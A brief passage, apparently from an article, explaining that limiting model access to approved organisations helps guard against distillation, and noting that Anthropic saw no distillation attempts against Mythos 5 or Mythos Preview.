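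Restricting who can use a model is more effective, though it denies the model to everyone else. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public. A distiller would first have to get access through an approved organisation, and a small group of known users is much easier to monitor than millions of accounts.
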